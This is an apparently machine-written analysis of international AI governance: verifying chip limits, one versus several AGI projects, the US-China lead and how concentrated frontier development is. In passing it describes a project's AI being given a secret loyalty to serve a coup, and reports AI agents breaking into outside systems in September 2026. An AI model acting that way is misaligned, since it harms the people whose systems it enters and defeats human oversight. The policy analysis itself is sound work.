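Enforcement begins with sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware, including in countries that never signed. The other members promise not to treat this as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise. Members may leave with 12 months' notice, but they must first hand over or disable their large chip clusters. The drafters acknowledge that penalties may not stop a determined state, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

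### Why inspectors can count chips

The computation in a training run depends on the number of chips and how long they run, so a government that limits the number of unmonitored chips also limits what anyone can train in secret. The draft sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic rate of use, these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to register every larger cluster and place it in a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips, and big data centres could stay where they are.

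Few companies can make the chips. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a longer essay by Miotti published in Persuasion in June 2026, lists the main ones: Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the lithography machines TSMC needs. Monitors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues note that China is building its own supply chain, which would need monitoring too.

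Older chips are harder to find because their owners have already spread them around the world. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses so much land and power that it is hard to hide. The drafters think intelligence services could probably locate one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find clusters that small, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and informants. The agreement would therefore be most reliable against the large secret project a state would need to catch up with today's frontier.

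The draft allows people to go on using existing models, so after finding the chips, inspectors would also have to distinguish running a model from training one. Training requires chips to exchange much more data, so operators could connect them with slow cables that are fast enough only for running models. Inspectors could also measure power use and repeat a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. Where none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices on the chips, which could replace many inspectors, to take two to five years to develop.

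### What escapes the count

The most serious gap comes from more efficient training. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after four years the 16 unmonitored chips could produce in about nine days a model that would take them two years now. A single invention can also save a great deal at once, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have done by cutting the requirement about sevenfold. A limit on computation would therefore become less effective unless governments also slowed the research, which is why the draft restricts it.

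That part is much harder to verify. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and think governments could keep track of many of them. But they admit a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could work unnoticed on an entirely different approach to AI. Several groups with small clusters might also train one model together over the internet. The draft bans research into methods for doing this outside monitored facilities, and asks governments to watch for people who buy up loose chips.

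Models that have already been released cannot be recalled. According to the drafters, 50 to 100 models had already used more computation than the proposed ceiling by mid-2025. The limit on further training would prevent large changes to the open-weight ones, but people could keep using them and might learn to get more out of them. In August 2025, the drafters thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up AI research much. They acknowledge that this could change and that it might be impossible to monitor every use of a model. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the assumption about speeding up research may already be the weakest one in the draft.

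### Objections to the draft

Much of the paper responds to objections. One is that waiting for clearer signs of danger would require less sacrifice. But nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Another objection is that a short pause might be long enough if AI could do the safety research itself. The paper replies that early systems might be too weak for the work or too untrustworthy to be given it. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a short pause would fail, and the paper accepts that five years might reduce the risk substantially.

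The halt would also have major drawbacks. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help design vaccines, and that a ban would block both. The draft's exceptions would preserve specialised medical AI, but not whatever a more capable general model could have contributed. Scher and colleagues concede this, and also that the halt would end the American lead and harm financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction, and they would find even a 10% chance of that intolerable.

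Many critics worry more about the power that a ban would give to governments. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that states already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. The comparison understates what the draft asks for, since few weapons bans involve monitoring commercial data centres and tracking researchers' jobs. The drafters themselves give a better answer, admitting the risk of abuse but saying they think the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

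They say that neither country had enough political support for this in mid-2025. They propose a gradual route that starts with a joint declaration and voluntary disclosures, moves on to secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and ends with binding limits. Officials from the two governments have since begun to talk, but the draft's early stages would require them to exchange information about particular systems and data centres.

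### How the limits would end

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that a ban on superintelligence would lead back to a common project. He was responding to a 2025 open letter that called for a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary, Ball asks how anyone could prove this without building it. He argues that governments would need an authorised place to try, and would end up running a joint monopoly on the technology, which he calls "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

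He has a point, because Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their limits. They also mention a safety field that has been solving problems for years, a scientific consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Starting with limits can therefore still lead to a common project, but much later and after the race has stopped.

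In a paper he presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke examines how an agreement of this kind should end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a limit on training computation, that some other states could still develop frontier AI, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. He then rates possible exit conditions by whether they track the real risk (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when they have been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave each state (sovereignty), and how well similar clauses have worked before (precedent). He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty.

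| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A fixed period expires | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

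These are one researcher's qualitative judgements, but the reasons for the project's middling score are useful. Finke agrees with its supporters that a single project could balance safety against speed better than competing companies do, and could make development more democratic. But setting up the project would only improve the conditions for careful work. The project would still have to decide when it was safe to continue, which is the hardest question.

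He also warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state. Few governments would want to create such a body, so limits that could end only once it existed might never end. If ending the limits also required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep everyone else under them by staying out. Finke assumes that the limits would continue to apply to all other developers, which would add to the project's power by making it the only lawful builder of more capable AI.

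Finke recommends a compromise, a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out what has to be true before development can resume. A state could withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. If the members couldn't agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the limits by two years or let them lapse, so a deadlock would favour whoever wants to resume. Scher and colleagues want the opposite default, an agreement of unlimited duration, which would favour whoever wants to wait. Members could leave it only after a year and without their chips.

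### What would settle the order

Much of the dispute over whether to start with shared limits or a shared project depends on questions that governments could investigate. One is whether rival states can inspect each other's data centres without revealing military and commercial secrets. American and Chinese inspectors could run a trial in which each side tries to find a training run that the other has hidden. If they failed, shared limits would be unenforceable, and so would the controls on outsiders that MAGIC and Forethought's treaty need. Only a project that relied on its lead over outsiders, like Belfield's, would be largely unaffected.

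The choice also depends on how quickly training would become more efficient once governments had restricted the research. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling to a third each year, a limit on computation would give governments a few years at most, and there would be a strong case for starting a shared project at once to use them. If progress slowed sharply, the limits might hold long enough for governments to decide about the project later.

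Safety researchers could help answer Ball's question by finding out how much they can learn from models below the ceiling. If the worst dangers appear only in more capable systems, somebody would have to build those systems under supervision before the limits could safely end. The remaining question, a political one, is whether Washington and Beijing would rather accept a veto over each other's training runs or a share in the same laboratory. As a small first step, they could test their willingness to accept the veto by giving each other notice of large training runs before either agrees to stop one.

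## The case for competing projects and for a national lead

Some people oppose a common project because they want several developers to keep watch on one another. Others oppose it because they want the United States to stay ahead of China, and sharing the work would give up that lead. These aims can conflict, because a government determined to win might merge its country's companies and end the rivalry that was supposed to keep them in check.

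### One Western project or several

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what would change if all Western developers of AGI merged into one project. It leaves aside a joint project with China. The note predates Forethought's draft treaty by more than a year and is more sceptical about merging.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think this gain could be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can also race each other, and governments could use regulation to give separate companies less reason to cut corners. Competition also rewards some kinds of caution. A company may examine a competitor's models for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, or build a safer product if customers can tell the difference. Nobody knows whether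 these incentives would outweigh the pressure to hurry once AGI is close.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. As Brundage argues, a merged project might gain a lead long enough to allow a pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it more efficiently. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the Western project. Beijing could also try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead it was.

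Theft matters because a copy of a model's weights is as good as the original. One project would have fewer systems to defend, more money for defending them and probably the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so attackers might try harder and start earlier. If it grew very large, it would have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson expect merging to make theft harder, but mostly for criminals and weaker states. China has the skill to keep trying and would have the strongest motive. A merger might therefore do more to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely than to protect the American lead.

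### Concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson give most weight to power. If there were only one project, no other organisation in the West would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The public would probably also get worse access to AI, because a single project could keep its best models to itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs or lose customers. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind systems far more capable than today's, so people without access would be much less able to shape their own lives.

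A single project would also be closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than several. Over time, the project and the government might stop being independent of each other. Hadshar and Davidson's worst case is a coup. Someone inside the project could give its AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone but would obey one person or group at a critical moment. With several projects, more outside experts could detect this, and the plotters would be less likely to have the only advanced AI.

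Some people also object to a single AGI project in principle, even if its leaders mean well. They sometimes compare it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even those who want to use it for good. An organisation that could take over the world leaves everyone else at its mercy, and people who depend on a kind master are still not free. Power also tends to corrupt because its holders no longer need to cooperate with others, and that need keeps most people's behaviour decent. It also attracts people who want power for its own sake. A coalition of countries would be less objectionable than a company or a single state, particularly if its citizens had approved it, but there might be no time to ask them if AI was improving very fast. These objections do not show that several projects would be better overall, because separate developers may fail to agree on safety standards.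 They could also collude, in which case they would not check each other's power.

Forethought's later note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI became, in effect, the government of the world. The project would decide whose instructions its AI obeyed. If the AI quickly designed much more capable successors, the project could become too powerful for any other state to resist. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could seize it first. The note concludes that the possibility of such a world government favours a project in which several democratic governments share power, since the others could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

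It supports this with simple arithmetic. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold. Going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people adds only about another factor of ten. On this measure, nearly all the gain comes from avoiding a dictatorship. But the measure ignores how much influence each person has, and people outside the coalition would have none. Partner governments would also be a weaker check than separate projects in one respect, because a government that disagreed with the rest would have a vote but no frontier AI of its own. Forethought presents its arguments as reasons in favour of such a project, not as an overall verdict.

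### A tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the Western projects would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

The guess depends partly on how dangerous AI is. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, and say that many others put it higher. A reader who thinks the danger is much greater might accept more concentrated power in return for a better chance of slowing down. They could also be wrong about security if a government can protect one project but not several. China might lack the chips to respond to a merger. They say they have not seen a convincing plan for a single project with effective checks, but someone might design one.

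They also assume that regulation could control the worst effects of competition between Western companies, but recent events make this look less likely, at least in Washington. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, in a month when AI companies disclosed new cases of their agents breaking into outside systems. This doesn't clearly favour a merger, because a government that can't regulate several companies well may not run one project well either. Hadshar and Davidson likewise say that good versions of both arrangements depend on a competent government.

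Some supporters of a merger think the cost of training will eventually leave only one developer anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both still make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies. They worry more that one company could get so far ahead through recursive self-improvement that nobody could catch up. Governments could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as chips.) These rules would limit the leader's advantage while keeping the companies separate.

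Mixed designs are also possible. One project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then license its models to many companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

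### Checks inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives the most direct reply to the worry about unchecked power. She proposes seven features, based on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, to make AGI development safer if the US government takes control of it. She takes no position on whether the government should do so.

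The most important feature is a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The board could block the project from training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Development would stop at set checkpoints until the staff had made a positive case that it was safe to continue, and both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Internal auditors would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Another unit would track rival countries' progress and prepare for crises such as stolen model weights, threats of military action and an attempted seizure of power within the project. The remaining features cover reporting, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research.

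The reporting rules are the most detailed. Technical staff would have to report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grew by a certain amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and the process would have to end in a resolution. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

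Most of these features would help a project that wants to be careful but might miss a warning or move too fast. They offer less protection against leaders who want to abuse their position. The board's refusal would have an effect only if the executive branch respected it, or if Congress and the courts could enforce it against a government that controlled the most powerful AI. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project with that much power from ignoring its own rules, and neither an auditor nor a reporting channel would do much to prevent this. Forethought's proposals to split the finished model between governments and give each founder a shutdown switch are more relevant because they give some control to people outside the host country, but a purely national project has no foreign partners to share control with.

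Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that, even without a formal ban, the government might use existing emergency powers to direct so many chips to its project that nobody else could train a frontier model. People disagree about how far those powers would reach. If the government did this, there would be no outside developers who might expose abuses, leaving only the project's internal checks.

### The argument for an American lead

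Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI to take over AI research soon after reaching human level, and then to become superintelligent quickly. He thought the first state to get there would have a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China. He also argued on safety grounds, much as Brundage did for a shared project, that a comfortable lead would leave time to make AI systems reliable. He predicted that the US government would become deeply involved in building AGI before the end of the decade, and criticised AI laboratories for protecting their secrets poorly.

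Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea the leading recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 members approved the report, which asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give their equipment the military's highest priority rating, so that suppliers filled those orders first.

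Despite the comparison, the recommendation would not necessarily require companies to merge, because the government can give contracts to several companies that continue to compete. The programme's goal is also unclear. The commission describes AGI first as AI that is at least as good as people in every area of thinking, and then as AI that would beat the best human minds at every task. A programme aiming for the first might stop well short of the second, which is closer to superintelligence.

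The commission called the United States and China "neck and neck" across important new technologies, with the leader depending on the field, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. President Donald Trump thinks the United States is ahead, and he also wants to race. On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks.

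Two weeks later, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he explained why he would not open up American work to China. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he said, adding that a country in the lead has no reason to open up, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a minimum of a year or a year and a half, and said some people thought it was two. He was still arguing against international control in November, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a June hearing at which members of Congress from both parties backed keeping the lead.

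Trump's reason is a serious obstacle to any project that includes China, since the leading country would be giving its partner something that the partner could not yet build. It is a much weaker argument against limits that apply equally to both countries, because a limit need not involve handing over any technology. Trump rejects those too, and said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His position also defeats Aschenbrenner's safety argument, because a lead gives a country time for caution only if its government is willing to give up some of that lead, and Trump has said he won't. What Hadshar and Davidson worried about in the politics of a pause is now actual policy, even without a merged project.

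### Whether a bid for dominance invites sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang responded to the idea of an American AGI race in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that a state can't expect its rivals to stand by while it tries to build superintelligence alone. If the state succeeds, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control of its AI, they may suffer with everyone else. The rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

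*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of more decentralised AI development, also warns that rivals might attack simply because they believed a single project was about to win. Forethought thinks countries outside the first AGI project could threaten war, withhold parts needed to make chips, steal the model or cut corners on safety to catch up. It sees this as a reason to offer them benefits and guarantees like those in its draft treaty. It thinks a coalition would be less vulnerable to such threats than one country, because the coalition would be militarily stronger, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

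The threat of sabotage would deter a project only if a rival noticed the project in time, believed it could be decisive, could seriously damage it, and was prepared for retaliation. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a strike on one in the United States would risk war with a nuclear power. A government that regards AI as an ordinary commercial technology would never take that risk. If Beijing shares Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", the risk may look more reasonable. Even successful sabotage would only delay a project, and a government that expected an attack might harden its sites and hurry, which would make the race more dangerous.

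The argument applies to any project that threatens to leave a major power behind, including an allied common project or a single company with a large enough lead. Spreading the work among several Western companies would give an attacker more targets to hit. It might also make each company's work look less like a bid for world domination.

### How long a lead lasts

A national lead is useful only if it lasts long enough for the leading state to use it. Trump gave no basis for his estimate of a year or more. Congressional evidence from November 2026 is mixed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI, finds that Chinese open-weight models perform near the frontier and that American firms already use them widely. It also finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on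 Chinese AI models in US systems* explains that developers do this by distillation, training one model on another's answers. According to the joint report, some Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect these answers.

The committee chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress both the threat and the copying. If they are right about distillation, though, a lead in capability may be short and still fairly secure, because copying helps a follower catch up quickly without teaching it how to build something better than the original. A lead in compute could last longer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report for 2026 finds that the gap in available computing power is still large, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).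 Chinese companies have narrowed the gap somewhat by renting Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, a practice that a new American rule is meant to stop.

Distillation also creates a conflict between the two cases against a common project. Hadshar and Davidson want companies to compete to sell their best models, because wide access keeps power spread out. But foreign developers can query and copy any model on sale. A government that cared most about its lead would restrict access to the best models, which would concentrate power at home. The two cases also call for different kinds of lead. A national lead should be long enough to allow a pause, whereas competing projects can check each other only if none gets far ahead.

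### Whether rivals check each other

To act as a check, a rival must be close in capability and able to see what is wrong with its competitor's models. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that once a model is on sale, people outside the company often find faults that its own testers missed. A rival can test a product in the same way, but it can't easily inspect a model that its competitor uses only internally, or examine the weights for a secret loyalty. These are the cases that matter most for a seizure of power. Competition would be a stronger check if companies had to let rivals or independent experts examine their unreleased models.

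The events of September 2026 are weak evidence about this. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development. One company's public commitment may have made it harder for the other to refuse, as the idea of a race to the top would predict. But both companies were under public pressure after a series of incidents, and OpenAI disclosed its own failures, so the pledge doesn't show that a rival would have found them. Better evidence would be a case in which one developer forced another to change course by exposing a serious danger it had hidden.

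## How fragmented AI development is

The argument from fragmentation assumes that many developers build advanced AI independently. Capability tests partly support this, since about ten developers have models within a year of the best one. But five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

### Developers near the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer seven points below the leader is roughly six months behind. On 1 September 2026, six developers (four American and two Chinese) were within seven points of the best score, and ten (six American and four Chinese) were within 14 points, or about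 a year.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
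| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 |

The best model from any other country on Epoch's list, by the French company Mistral, was 20 points behind, or nearly a year and a half.

The count depends heavily on the cut-off. Only OpenAI was within five points of Anthropic, but seven developers were within seven and a half. A single release can also change the count. The list ends just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line predicted a record of about 165 for early September, and a model with that score would have left only OpenAI and Anthropic within seven points of the lead until the others caught up.

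By the same calculation, five developers were within seven points on 1 September 2025, and seven were within 14. In a year, the leading group gained one member, Moonshot, and the wider group grew by three.

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes a more dramatic change. The company's Intelligence Index averages tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In early June 2026, two developers had a model that scored above 50, and by mid-July six did. But 50 is a fixed mark, so more developers will pass it as models improve, even if they get no closer to the leader. The six were Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot (57), SpaceX (54), and Z.ai and Meta (51 each). Epoch's leading six also consist of four American and two Chinese developers, but include Google and Alibaba instead of Z.ai and Meta.

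More recent results come from a single test, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which gives models realistic tasks from 44 occupations and rates them by comparing their work in pairs. In late November, the top models, from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, were within ten points of one another, less than the margin of error of about 25. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a model with a ten-point lead would win about 51 of 100 comparisons. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google came next. OpenAI had no model in the top 15, but it had the second-best model on Artificial Analysis' overall index that month, so a count of leading developers based on this test alone would leave it out.

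### Who has held the lead

By Epoch's scores, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the lead between March 2023 and September 2026, though far more developers came close. The lead passed from one company to another nine times. OpenAI held it for about four-fifths of that period, and Google led twice, for less than a month each time. Some of these changes mean little. For example, Anthropic first overtook OpenAI by 0.3 points, when the uncertainty in each score was several points.

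GPT-4 was the leading model for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI notes that no model has led for that long since, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A company can stay ahead for longer by releasing new models. OpenAI led from April to November 2025 with four models in a row, released about two months apart. That pace is hard to reconcile with the breathing room that Brundage hopes a lead would give a common project.

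### The American lead over China

In September 2026, Trump said that the United States led by at least a year, which is longer than the usual measured gap. According to Epoch AI, every model to set the record since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The newer scores put the gap near the minimum. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a little over four months after an American model first passed its score.

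Trump spoke about ten weeks later, so the American record could have risen by then. Epoch's trend line for late September was at about 166, nearly nine points above Kimi K3, which would be a lead of seven or eight months. A lead of a full year would have required an American score of about 171, close to the top of the range Epoch thought likely for that date. A lead of eighteen months or two years would be longer than any gap Epoch has measured.

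He may have been thinking of something else, such as America's larger supply of chips or its companies' unreleased models. Test scores could also understate the lead. If Chinese developers have trained their models on American models' answers, as the House committee alleges, the Chinese models may do better on familiar tests than on new problems. That would cast doubt on the four-month figure, but it wouldn't show that the lead is a year.

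### Open-weight models

Epoch's data also allow a rough estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, seven months after a closed model passed its score. The delay was about five months for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and seven and a half for DeepSeek-V3.2. These delays resemble those of Chinese models because the models are largely the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that in April 2026 all ten of the best open-weight models came from laboratories based in China.

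Open-weight models improved quickly that spring and summer. The best of them scored 44 on the Intelligence Index in mid-June, when Claude Fable 5 led with 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored 51 shortly afterwards.

Small models are improving too. In August, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had scored within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. Smaller models run on much cheaper hardware, so many more organisations can use and modify them. The counts above exclude these organisations because they adapt other developers' models instead of training their own from scratch.

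### New laboratories

Many researchers have also left the large companies to start their own. The Economist counted 29 such laboratories founded within two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, fewer than 35% had released a commercial product and only slightly more than half had published any code. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia.

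Few of these laboratories add to the number of frontier developers. Of the two that Singh describes in most detail, only Thinking Machines appears in Epoch's top ten, and it is nearly a year behind. Money is one obstacle, since the $23 billion is less than half of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But a small laboratory could matter if it found a much cheaper way to train advanced models, because larger companies would copy the method and more developers could afford to compete. Such a method would be hard to detect in advance, since many of the laboratories publish little.

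### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner, but American companies clearly hold well over half. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Ownership doesn't show who is using the chips, though, because a Chinese developer may rent them from an American company's data centre in another country.

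OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Google's own AI laboratory gets only some of Google's chips, because the company rents some out and uses others for its ordinary business.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. The rest could in principle support other developers, although much of it is already used for other purposes.

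### An effective number of developers

A simple count gives a large developer and a newcomer equal weight. One way to correct for this is to calculate the effective number of developers, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. Five developers with equal shares have an effective number of five. In an invented example where their shares are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.285. The effective number is then about 3.5, meaning that these five developers are about as concentrated as 3.5 equal ones.

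Epoch's estimates for December 2025 make this possible for real companies. They give each developer's compute as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
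| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceX | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 0.222 |

One divided by 0.222 is about 4.5. The estimates are uncertain, particularly for Google and Meta, and values within Epoch's ranges could give a result from about 3.6 to 4.9. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind merged, the result would fall to 2.7, although four organisations would remain.

This figure covers only these five companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the project began with the largest American developers because its researchers know that industry better. Adding Chinese developers would raise the figure.

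The effective number of AI compute owners worldwide can't be calculated in the same way without each company's share, but it has an upper limit. If the five largest owners split their 71% equally and countless tiny owners held the rest, the effective number would be just under ten. The real number must be lower because the five shares are unequal, with Google's the largest.

### How a chokepoint could restrain many developers

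A chokepoint is a stage of production that a few suppliers control and that their customers cannot easily replace. A government could use one to restrain developers without their agreement, by regulating the suppliers they depend on. If ten developers all needed chips from one supplier, the government with authority over that supplier could require a licence for each sale and give licences only to buyers who accepted inspections.

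The AI supply chain has several successive chokepoints: ASML's machines, TSMC's factories, Nvidia's chip designs and the cloud companies that rent the finished chips to developers. Demand is also concentrated. Four or five customers have provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The stages with the fewest companies are also the furthest from the developers. ASML knows which factory gets each machine, but not which models the factory's chips will train. Nvidia knows which cloud company bought its chips. Only the cloud company knows which developer is renting them, and it can cut off that customer without affecting the others. A government that wanted to stop one kind of training would probably have to work through the cloud companies, even though they outnumber the companies at earlier stages.

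This control could be severe for some developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that a single Amazon site in Indiana had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, probably all or mostly for Anthropic. That would be about two-fifths of Anthropic's total. Anthropic has since added suppliers, which presumably makes it harder to cut off.

Nvidia is less of a chokepoint than its market position suggests. Epoch AI finds that Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, mainly because it designs its own chips. Amazon's chips may have supplied more than half of Anthropic's compute in late 2025. Restrictions on Nvidia alone wouldn't cover either company's chips. But companies that design their own chips still need an advanced factory to make them, so TSMC and ASML would be harder to avoid.

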